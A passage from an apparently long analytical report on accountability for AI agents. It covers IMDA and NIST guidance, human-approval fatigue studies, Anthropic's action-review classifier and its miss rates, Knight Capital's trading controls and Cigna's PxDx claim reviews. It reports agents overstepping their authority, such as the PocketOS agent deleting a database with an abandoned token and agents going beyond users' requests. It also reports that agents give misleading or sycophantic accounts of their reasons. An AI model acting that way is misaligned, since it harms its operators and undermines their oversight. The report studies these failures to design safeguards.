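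Neither answer settles who should pay. In the PocketOS deletion, nobody doubted which step did the damage, and the dispute was about the token and the backups. Decisions about both came before the run, so a log of the run would show their effects but not who made them or why. The shop would also need records of who issued each token, who set each limit and when any token or limit changed.

Attribution can be useful for routine maintenance even when it is often wrong about single cases. In the part of Who&When built on one hand-crafted system, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods identified the agent that caused the most failures. A shop with several hundred bad refunds could use such a tool to decide which step to examine first.

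### Stated reasons and recorded actions

Attribution tools depend heavily on what agents write about their own work. Xu and Gao asked three models to find the faulty step in runs of a text-game agent, and the models found it in 56% to 59% of cases. Removing the agent's written reasoning lowered their scores by 42 to 46 percentage points. The drop may be smaller for natural failures, because errors inserted for a test leave clear signs in the reasoning. Still, a tool that relies on an agent's account can repeat the errors in that account.

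As with the PocketOS agent's "confession", a model's stated reason may not match the process behind its choice, so the explanation is weaker evidence than a recorded action. Gabison and Xian add that models may tell people what they want to hear (sycophancy) or lead them to believe something false. If a manager asks a refund agent whether it ignored the limit, it may say yes only because the question suggests that answer.

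The shop should still keep the model's reasons, labelled as model output, because they can suggest what to test. If the model wrote that a manager had agreed to 900 euros, an investigator can check whether a sentence in the stored complaint makes that claim. The investigator can run the same model version on the complaint many times, with and without the sentence, since a single run might differ by chance. If the model usually proposes 900 euros with the sentence and 140 without it, the shop has much better evidence of the cause than the model's explanation.

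## Singapore's framework for agents and the evidence on human approval

The log of the disputed refund shows which employee approved the 140 euros, but it can't show whether that employee read the complaint. Official guidance on agents relies heavily on approvals like this one. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, has published one of the fullest examples of such guidance. Its advice can be tested against recent data on how people answer agents' requests.

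IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. Version 1.5, released in May after more than 60 companies had commented, added advice to track how often human reviewers overrule an agent.

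Compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as lawyers at Bird & Bird explain in Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. A shop that ignored the framework would face no penalty for that alone, but a customer suing for negligence could cite the framework as evidence of what a careful shop would have done, though it wouldn't bind the court. European Union law, by contrast, requires human oversight for some systems.

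### Assessing a use and limiting the agent

IMDA advises deployers to consider first whether to use an agent at all, since a fixed workflow suits some tasks better. It assesses risk by how likely a failure is and how much damage it would do. The potential damage is greater when the agent can access sensitive data, change records as well as read them, or take actions that are hard to undo. Failure is more likely when the agent chooses its own steps, the task is complex, or the agent reads outside material that may contain planted instructions. The risk factors in version 1.5 also include the complexity of the whole system and the use of another company's agent, which the deployer may be unable to inspect.

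The framework separates an agent's "action-space", which is everything its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is its freedom to decide how to reach a goal. An organisation can reduce the action-space by withdrawing tools, and reduce autonomy by making the agent follow a written procedure. IMDA prefers limits that software enforces to instructions in a prompt, and the PocketOS deletion supports that preference. IMDA also wants organisations to be able to take a faulty agent offline.

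Each agent should have its own verifiable identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A central register should list all agents and their permissions, and logs should show whether an agent acted independently or for a particular user. Permissions should normally expire. As in the delegation rule described earlier, they should not exceed what the task requires or what the person granting them is allowed to do. IMDA concedes that current identity systems do not work well for agents that serve several users or create further agents.

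### Responsibility, monitoring and notice

IMDA divides responsibility inside the organisation by role. Senior managers decide which uses to permit, product teams build and test the agent, security teams set baseline protections, and users follow the rules and report faults. Contracts should specify outside suppliers' obligations on security, performance and data protection. If a supplier doesn't offer access tokens with limited permissions or logs of tool calls, the organisation should consider another product or give the agent less to do.

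Before launch, the organisation should repeatedly test whole runs of the agent, including whether it calls the right tools and sends cases to a person when it should. The organisation should then release the agent gradually. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, first gave coding agents to its own staff, for use on low-risk systems and without connections to external tool servers. After launch, alerts should cover events such as repeated failed tool calls, and a serious alert should pause the agent until someone has reviewed it. If the person who approves actions is unreachable, the software should refuse the action. Changes to the model or its tools should trigger a new review, with more scrutiny for riskier changes.

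The shop should tell customers, when they make contact, that they are dealing with an agent, what it is allowed to decide, how it uses their data and which person to contact if something goes wrong. Most of this could go in a short notice above the complaint form. IMDA also suggests asking users to double-check what an agent tells them. This is a weak safeguard for refunds, because a customer can check the amount but not whether the shop applied its policy correctly. Employees who work with agents need training in common failures, and enough practice at the underlying work to take over if the agent stops.

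### Sorting the refund workflow's actions

One of the framework's case studies shows how to turn this advice into a procedure. Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, scored each type of internal IT request by how serious a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review it. An agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

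Dayos reports savings of 121,000 dollars a year in licence fees but gives no error rate. Its first tier also looks too permissive, because the agent proposes a solution and the requester confirms it. An impostor who asks for someone else's password reset could therefore confirm the reset too. Dayos also treats access requests as fully reversible, although withdrawing access does not recover data that has already been copied. The refund procedure should therefore also include a check on whether outsiders can influence the action.

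The shop would first list every action its agents' credentials allow, including ones nobody expects them to take, and remove those the work doesn't need. For each remaining action, it would ask whether staff could undo it, how much harm it could do, and which details come from outside.

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Possible harm | Outside influence | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order | Nothing to undo | Small if the order is the customer's own | Complaint gives the order number | Automatic, after an ownership check |
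| Refund within the 200-euro, 30-day total, to the original card | Rarely | At most 200 euros per customer in 30 days | Complaint gives the reason | Automatic, with samples checked later |
| Refund above that total, to the original card | Rarely | Price of the order | Complaint gives the reason | Approval required |
| Send a reply the model has written | No | Disclosure of personal data | Complaint may steer the wording | Approval required |
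| Change a delivery address | Until the next parcel leaves | Lost parcel or account takeover | Complaint gives the address | Approval required |
| Refund to a different card | Rarely | Price of the order | Complaint gives the destination | Forbidden to the agent |
| Delete accounts, raise the refund limit or create tokens | Often not | Loss across many customers | Planted text could request it | Forbidden to the agent |

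IMDA's framework lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but elsewhere it gives the example of requiring approval only above a set amount. The second approach suits the shop's small automatic refunds better, because the cap keeps each customer's possible gain small. To avoid a backlog of replies, the shop could send fixed wording automatically and require approval only for text the model has written.

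Software has to enforce all three treatments. "Forbidden" should mean that no credential the agent can use permits the action, and "approval required" should mean that the payment application will not act without an employee's login. Fixed code should assign the treatment, just as it sets the minimum level of review in the onboarding design.

### How often people approve

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to requests after seeing too many. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. If an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and the user refuses 70, the acceptance rate is 93% whether those 70 include all the harmful requests or none of them.

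The same problem affects one of IMDA's main audits. IMDA advises organisations to measure how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and suggests that a low rate may indicate rubber-stamping. A low rate could also mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes. Response times are more informative at the extremes, as with the insurers' batch sign-offs described later. A better test would be to slip some claims known to be bad into the queue and count how many the reviewers stop.

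Anthropic's usage study, which appears in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that users let Claude Code run without manual approval more often as they gain experience. New users do so in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, and people with at least 750 sessions do so in more than 40%, according to jc-aiwiki, a site of notes on AI research. But users also interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%.

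The figures are consistent with experienced users replacing approval with supervision. But users who have switched off the prompts have fewer other ways to stop an action, so they may interrupt more often without paying closer attention. Manual approval is also the default, according to Anthropic's text in The Greek Courier, so part of the trend may be people changing the settings to suit themselves. Those who stay for 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with agents from the start.

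Independent evidence suggests that people who carefully review an agent's output don't always review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than those who didn't. The sample was not representative and people described their own habits, so the exact percentage matters less than the gap between how they reviewed code and how they reviewed actions. A developer can inspect every line of code and still miss a command that copied a password, because the command leaves no trace in the code.

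Prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to run actions without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't make the action's effect clear. For example, a request to run a routine-looking setup script doesn't show what the script will delete. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often approval works.

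### How many bad actions reviewers catch

A controlled experiment can measure this because the researcher knows which actions are bad. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks such as email and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action let through 96 of 238 overreaches (40%).

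In a second group, a model reviewed the actions and blocked about 54% of the overreaches. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40%. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved many of the requests. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaches that went ahead in this group.

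The participants had no money or files of their own at stake, and some may have approved an extra action because it seemed useful. Real agents probably overreach in fewer than 7 of 18 cases, which could make reviewers less alert. A trained refund employee with a clear policy might do better than Yan's participants. Still, an organisation that counts on a reviewer to catch nearly everything should have its own evidence that the reviewer does so.

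Anthropic's alternative is a model that reviews Claude Code's riskier actions. A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check decides whether to block it. The first check alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and adding the second cut this to 0.4%. But in a set of 52 dangerous actions from real use, adding the second check raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few examples, the true rate with both checks could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

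In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. The reviewing model does not receive the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read, so neither can influence its decision. A shop should be similarly wary of an approval screen that shows an employee only the refund model's argument for paying. Anthropic says the tool is much better than having no checks but does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

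### Approving each action or monitoring the run

Blockchain.News reports that Anthropic's researchers oppose rules requiring human approval of every action, because they think such rules would add friction without making people safer. The researchers favour better monitoring after release. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since each approval prompt makes its product less convenient, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports part of it.

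Monitoring works only if someone can notice a problem and act before the harm is complete. The PocketOS agent deleted the database in nine seconds, too quickly for a person watching the log to intervene. The transfers in the Binance theft continued for almost four hours, so an alarm and a working stop button could have saved much of the money. IMDA warns that agents may act too quickly for oversight to prevent harm.

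Approval comes before the action, so it is better than monitoring at preventing fast, irreversible harm, provided the reviewer is paying attention. Monitoring can reveal patterns that no single request would show, such as 40 complaints with the same wording. The shop can make monitoring more useful by holding automatic refunds until the evening. An employee who spots the 40 complaints at noon can then cancel those refunds, and honest customers wait only a few hours longer.

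### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on how systems identify an agent and determine what it may do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how existing security standards could work for agents. In the February draft, NIST asks how to link an agent's actions to a person's authorisation, how to keep reliable logs, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need. The planned result is a practice guide with worked examples.

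The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In November, NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed it as seeking comments. In a separate NIST inquiry into agent security, companies broadly agreed that NIST's identity guidelines are a sound foundation but incomplete for agents, according to *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026).

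Two of the people behind the project give firmer advice in a NIST blog post, *Back to the Future*. They want agents to have their own credentials instead of borrowing a person's, and tokens to be short-lived and narrow in scope. They warn that an agent may find abandoned credentials and use them, as the PocketOS agent did. They also point to standards for more specific permissions, which could let a token authorise payment for one order instead of payments in general. Other standards they mention could narrow authority as one agent delegates to another. IMDA wants similar limits but gives less technical detail.

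IMDA and the NIST post differ mainly over human approval. IMDA treats checkpoints as a main way to keep people accountable, and tries to keep the checkpoints effective through training and audits. The NIST post argues that heavy reliance on approvals can undermine accountability, because people who see constant requests start clicking "allow" by reflex. The log then records a decision under the name of someone who never really made it. The disagreement is partly one of emphasis, since IMDA also warns of fatigue and says people can't continuously oversee every workflow at scale.

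The NIST project covers agents inside organisations, but not those from untrusted outside sources. If a customer sends their own AI agent to argue for a refund, the project's first guide will not address how the shop should identify it. According to the NIST post, businesses may struggle to tell such an agent from a person, especially if the customer has shared a password. IMDA's framework covers what the shop should tell its customers, but it doesn't solve the problem of telling agents from people either.

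### Fewer approvals, and actions no agent should take

Fewer approvals give employees more time for each one. An employee who handles 720 requests in six hours has 30 seconds for each, while one who handles 60 has six minutes and can open the order record and look at the photograph. But cutting prompts isn't enough. In Yan's experiment, standing rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, yet more overreaches went ahead than when people had to approve every action. The shop can safely drop approval for small refunds only because the payment application enforces the cap and the destination.

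The remaining requests should make the decision easy to understand. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, recommends showing an action's consequences and whether it is reversible. It also suggests letting people rule out a whole approach, not just a single action, so that the agent doesn't propose a slight variation. Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's case studies, adds plain-language explanations to complex commands. For the disputed refund, the screen could show the proposed 900 euros beside the 140-euro price and state that the higher figure came from the customer's message. As with the audit log, these facts should come from stored records, not the model.

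Even a good approval screen may not protect adequately against the most harmful actions. Suppose an agent proposes deleting the customer database once in 10,000 runs, and reviewers approve 40% of such requests, as they did with overreaches in Yan's experiment. They would then approve one deletion every 25,000 runs on average, or about every 25 days at 1,000 runs a day. Both rates are only illustrative for a shop, but a business could tolerate a mistaken 140-euro refund that often, but not the loss of its records. If the agent has no permission to delete the database, it can't cause the loss this way, even if a reviewer approves the request.

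People also delete databases by mistake, so reserving an action for employees doesn't make it safe. A ban can also backfire if staff find it so inconvenient that they lend the agent their own logins. Consumers will likewise keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one, according to the NIST post. Dayos plans to reconsider some of its banned actions as safeguards improve, which seems sensible for routine software releases. Letting a refund agent raise its own spending limit is much harder to justify, because the limit exists to contain that agent's mistakes. If complaints suggest that 200 euros is too low, the agent can report the pattern and the finance department can change the figure in a system the agent can't access.

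## Knight Capital and the trading rule that requires hard limits

The shop can choose whether to keep its refund limit out of the agent's reach, but since 2011 the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) has required American stockbrokers to check orders against preset limits before sending them to an exchange. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and lost more than 460 million dollars. The software that sent the orders followed fixed code and used no AI model.

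The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers and stock markets, investigated the loss. Its 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, traces the loss to a mistake in installing new software.

### Old code on the eighth server

Knight's order-routing software, SMARS, split each incoming "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to different trading venues. In July 2012 Knight was updating SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for individual investors that was due to start on 1 August.

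The new code was to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. On the eighth server, the flag still started Power Peg.

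Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which then no longer stopped when the order was filled.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that named SMARS and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them on arrival, and nobody acted on them.

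After the market opened, seven servers worked correctly while the eighth sent child orders continuously. From 212 parent orders, SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this to SMARS. Knight ended up with about 3.5 billion dollars of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about 3.15 billion dollars of shares it did not own in 74 others.

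Staff looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which caused new orders to start Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting SMARS before looking for the cause would probably have prevented much of the loss.

### The rule, provision by provision

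The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, partly because some brokers let customers send orders straight to exchanges under the broker's identifier, with no checks at all. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), the document that adopted and explained the rule, gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at 20 dollars. If nobody notices for two minutes, the orders add up to:

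1,000 × 120 × 300 × 20 = 720 million dollars

Knight's loss came less than two years later. The table sets the rule's provisions beside the SEC's findings.

| Provision | What the broker must do | Finding against Knight |
|---|---|---|
| (b) General duty | Keep a documented system of controls, reasonably designed to manage the risks of market access | Breach: incomplete description of controls; inadequate procedures for installing code and handling incidents |
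| (c)(1)(i) Financial limits | Reject orders that would exceed a preset limit for a customer or for the whole firm | Breach: no firm-wide limit that could block orders |
| (c)(1)(ii) Erroneous orders | Reject orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates | Breach: no adequate check on orders leaving SMARS |
| (c)(2) Regulatory checks | Block orders that break trading rules; admit only authorised users; send trade reports to surveillance staff at once | No breach found |
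| (d) Control | Keep the controls under the broker's direct and exclusive control | No breach found |
| (e) Review and certification | Review the controls at least once a year; have the chief executive certify them annually | Breach: inadequate reviews and a defective certificate |

Knight also broke separate rules on short selling, because it had not marked the unintended sales correctly or arranged to borrow the shares.

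The financial limits apply to orders sent, whether or not they have led to trades. If a customer with a $1 million limit has sent orders worth $900,000, the broker must normally reject another order for $200,000, even if no trade has taken place yet. The SEC lets brokers count orders at less than their full value if reliable models show that many orders never lead to trades.

A broker may also divide the 1 million dollars into limits of 200,000 at each of five exchanges, but it can't then move the unused part of one exchange's limit to another. A shop with several refund agents could divide its daily budget in the same way. Two agents could then never both spend the last 140 euros, although one might have to stop while another still had money left.

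The check for erroneous orders catches mistakes that a limit on value would miss. In one of the SEC's examples, someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at 2 dollars enters 2 shares at 2,000 dollars. Both orders come to 4,000 dollars, so only a comparison with the market price reveals the mistake. Similarly, a 140-euro refund for a 40-euro kettle would pass the shop's 200-euro limit, and only a comparison with the order record would reveal the mistake.

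### Limits that could not stop an order

Knight had limits, but they could not stop SMARS. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after trades. It had no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but they could not use the tool to block orders.

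Knight also checked many orders before they reached SMARS, but those checks could not catch the erroneous orders because SMARS itself created them. The SEC found that Knight needed a check immediately before orders went to the market. The refund workflow has the same gap if the rules engine runs its check on the amount before the model proposes the refund. The SEC also suggested comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. A shop could similarly have its payment application refuse a second payment on any claim.

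The annual review should have found these gaps. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. Its later reviews never considered whether SMARS might malfunction.

In March 2012 Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, when the certificate should have stated that its controls did comply. The wording was an accident that the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements, all believing that Knight complied. Certification gives executives a reason to ask questions, but these nine signatures added little because the reviews behind them had missed the main risk.

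### A duty on the firm with access

In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. It also censured Knight, ordered it not to break the rules again and required it to pay for an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was under 3% of the trading loss, so the loss was a much larger deterrent. But the risk of such a loss had not led Knight to install adequate controls, which is a good argument for a duty that regulators can enforce before anything goes wrong.

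The duty falls on the broker whose identifier the order carries, regardless of who wrote the algorithm. It covers the broker's own trading as well as its customers' orders, and it would also apply if an AI model chose the orders. A broker can't simply accept a customer's assurance that the customer has suitable controls. It may use checks that an exchange provides, but it remains responsible for them. It may pass certain regulatory checks to a customer that is also a broker and better placed to run them. According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, SEC staff added in 2014 that this customer must not be trading for its own account.

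The SEC found that Knight had acted "willfully", but it did not have to prove that Knight intended to break the rule. In securities law, "willfully" means only that a firm knew what it was doing, even if it did not know that it was breaking a rule. The rule does not impose strict liability, because it requires only that controls be "reasonably designed", so a broker with sound controls could suffer a loss without breaching it.

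A firm can breach the trading rule even if no loss occurs. The SEC found that Knight was violating it by July 2011, more than a year before the faulty trades. A negligence claim, by contrast, requires harm and proof of what caused it. An inspector enforcing a similar duty on refund workflows would only have to check whether the payment application had a working limit.

The rule does less to help people who have already been harmed. During the 45 minutes, 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half of their volume, so some investors got worse prices and others got better ones. The penalty went to the US Treasury, and the order did not compensate those investors.

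The rule would also be harder to apply to small businesses. A large broker can build its own checks, whereas PocketOS depended on the tokens that Railway offered. If the law put the whole duty on companies like PocketOS, they could comply only by building their own controls or finding a platform with suitable ones. A similar rule for agents might therefore have to require platforms to provide those controls.

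### FINRA's advice on AI agents

FINRA, the industry body that regulates US brokerage firms, first discussed AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, released on 9 December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The report's *GenAI* section warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed their authority, misuse sensitive data or pursue badly designed goals. They may also lack specialist knowledge, and their steps can be hard to trace. FINRA asked firms to consider how to monitor agents' access, record their actions, restrict their behaviour and involve people. It set no specific limits, but noted that its existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses.

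In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, Greg Ruppert, described six types of agent that brokerage firms were beginning to explore. One type devises trading strategies and carries out trades, with varying amounts of human oversight. Ruppert said the post created no new legal requirements.

FINRA's 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026, gives firmer advice. It suggests giving agents narrow access and keeping them out of systems for trading, payments and account changes (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). It also recommends detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down, which could have helped Knight's staff in 2012. A quarter of firms told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, though that figure covers more than agents.

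FINRA's non-binding advice to keep agents out of trading systems is stricter than the Market Access Rule, which is binding but lets any algorithm trade as long as the broker has adequate checks. A firm that followed this advice could not use the trading agents that Ruppert described in January. FINRA's caution is understandable, because checking an order's size doesn't establish whether the trade suits the customer.

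### Which actions have a measurable limit?

The Market Access Rule works partly because every order has a price and a size, and software can compare the price with the market. Many actions in an agentic workflow have no such figures, or have figures that are a poor measure of the possible harm.

| Action | What software can measure first | Harm that could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Amount, destination and total so far | A small refund on a false claim |
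| Model call | Maximum cost and total spending | A cheap call that leads to a harmful action |
| Deletion | Number and size of items | One vital record |
| Message | Number of messages and recipients | One email that discloses a home address |
| Database change | Number of records and which fields | One edit that makes an attacker an administrator |

The shop's payments are the closest equivalent to Knight's orders. The shop's 30-day limit applies to each customer separately, but a fault like Knight's could affect thousands of customers at once. If the workflow wrongly refunded 140 euros to each of 5,000 customers, the shop would lose 700,000 euros without exceeding any customer's limit. The Market Access Rule also requires a limit for the whole firm. If the shop capped total refunds at 5,000 euros a day, the payment application would stop after 35 such refunds, having paid out 4,900 euros.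 Some honest customers might then have to wait until an employee had investigated the cause.

A hard limit also works for computing costs, even though the exact cost of a model call is known only after the model answers. The software can cap the length of the answer, work out the highest possible cost and reserve that amount before making the call. If each call can cost at most 2 cents and the daily budget is 50 euros, a workflow stuck in a loop can make no more than 2,500 calls a day.

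Limiting the number of deletions helps in some cases. A limit of 100 files an hour would have stopped the Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes, but it would have allowed the PocketOS deletion, which removed only one volume. To stop that deletion, the software would have needed to check the volume's size or whether it held production data. Delaying deletions is often better protection because it works even when nobody has predicted which item matters.

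A limit on the number of messages can stop a flood of them, but the harm from a single email depends on its contents and recipient. It may also depend on what the agent read beforehand, and addressing that requires the limits on sequences described earlier. A single database change can also do harm. In AppOmni's tests on ServiceNow, changing one user's role was enough to create an administrator.

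The Market Access Rule also contains non-numerical limits. Brokers must block orders for securities that a customer may not trade, and must keep unauthorised people out of their trading systems. A comparable duty for agents could require software to refuse any change to an administrator's role or any email to an address outside the case record. Software can enforce these limits by looking up the role and the address. A legal duty to stop replies to approved addresses from revealing too much would have to rely on a person or a second model reading each message before it goes out.

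## Insurance claims: when human sign-off takes seconds

Many US states already require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. Plaintiffs suing Cigna and UnitedHealth question whether a doctor's sign-off is enough when software has already produced the answer. Neither case has reached trial, and the main facts are still in dispute.

### How a claim went through PxDx

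PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is a Cigna system that compares the treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. It applies a fixed list, so it is a rules engine. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors used it to reject more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022. According to internal documents, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request.

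Before PxDx, a nurse and then a doctor would normally check a claim before Cigna refused it. These checks could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often paid small bills without them. PxDx made refusals cheap. Cigna added a nerve test to the list after estimating in 2014 that this would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal.

The table compares the plaintiffs' account, in their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), with Cigna's public statements and court filings.

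| Step | Plaintiffs' account | Cigna's account | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Software compares the codes on the bill | An algorithm looks for mismatches | Software matches codes and is not an algorithm | Matching admitted, label disputed |
| 2. The codes match | Not the subject of the claim | Cigna pays automatically | Cigna's account |
| 3. The codes do not match | The software denies the claim | The software sends the claim to a medical director | Disputed |
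| 4. A medical director signs | Doctors sign in batches without opening patient files | Doctors review each claim and can approve the denial | Sign-off admitted, real review disputed |
| 5. The patient gets a letter | Cigna often hides the role of PxDx | A separate letter explains each PxDx denial | Court accepted Cigna's evidence for three plaintiffs |

Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to speed up payments for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, using software that is "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". On a separate fact page, Cigna says it automatically pays 94% of the claims that PxDx checks. The check comes after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from getting care, and doctors in Cigna's network should not bill patients for a refused claim. None of this contradicts ProPublica's figures, because a system can pay most claims quickly and still refuse the rest without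 a proper review.

Cigna is right that matching codes against a list is not machine learning. Its claim that PxDx is not an algorithm is harder to accept, because a fixed procedure for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) repeats the denial but admits using PxDx to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. This admission matters more than whether PxDx is called an algorithm, because the plaintiffs say their policies required a medical director to make that decision.

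Cigna's lawyers say in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information" on the claim. The lawyers do not mention the patient's medical records. So the two sides may disagree more about whether checking codes against a policy counts as a medical decision than about what the doctors looked at.

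### What review times can prove

Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. If it is right, it reveals a lot even though it is only an average. No review can take less than zero seconds, so a few long reviews would use up the whole average:

share of reviews lasting at least t seconds ≤ 1.2 ÷ t

Doctors spent about 100 hours in total reviewing the 300,000 rejected claims. At least 264,000 of the reviews (88%) took under ten seconds each, and at most 4% could have taken thirty seconds or more.

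The number of rejections is also evidence of quick sign-off, and it doesn't depend on the disputed average. Cigna gave its medical directors monthly scorecards, and ProPublica reports that one director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. A doctor who did nothing else for eight hours on each of about 41 working days would have had just under ten seconds per claim.

Cigna's best reply is probably that doctors can review similar claims together. Becker's, a healthcare trade publication, reports in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* that Cigna sends a doctor no more than 50 claims at a time. At 1.2 seconds each, 50 claims take a minute. A doctor who knows the vitamin D policy could perhaps scan 50 vitamin D claims in that time and confirm that none lists a qualifying diagnosis. But a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that 50 claims took ten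 seconds, too short even for such a scan. The original logs could help settle this if they show whether each batch contained similar claims and which screens the doctor opened.

A short review time is strong evidence that the doctor did not read the case closely, because it limits how much they could have read. A long review time proves less, since the doctor may have left the case open while doing something else. An approval rate is also weaker evidence, as with the permission prompts discussed earlier.

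### Whether the refusals were right

A one-second refusal can still be correct. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the patient has none of them, a doctor who spent an hour on the file should reach the same answer as the software. Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that the system identified claims Cigna had a right to deny.

A slower review can also be wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna used PxDx to refuse payment. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer then found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. The second doctor's reasoning would rule out coverage for any patient's first test, however long the doctor spent on the file.

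Reversals on appeal are a limited measure of mistakes because few patients seem to appeal. The original 2023 complaint against UnitedHealth alleged that over 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. But Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. The complaint against Cigna puts the appeal rate at about 0.2%, though that figure comes from data on insurance marketplace plans, not PxDx.

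Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, patients appeal 50 of them, and reviewers reverse 45, or 90% of those appealed. If the reviewers are right, 45 refusals were wrong and 5 were correct. Nobody has checked the other 950, so the error rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 4.5% to 99.5%. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the overall error rate would be lower than 90%. But very ill patients may have strong cases and be unable to pursue them.

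Some reversals also reflect new information. Cigna says a doctor's office can resubmit a claim with an updated diagnosis code and get paid automatically. If the first code was a clerical mistake, the payment doesn't show that the medical director misjudged the evidence available at the time. To estimate the error rate, independent doctors would need to review a random sample of refusals, including those patients never appealed.

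### What survived in Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

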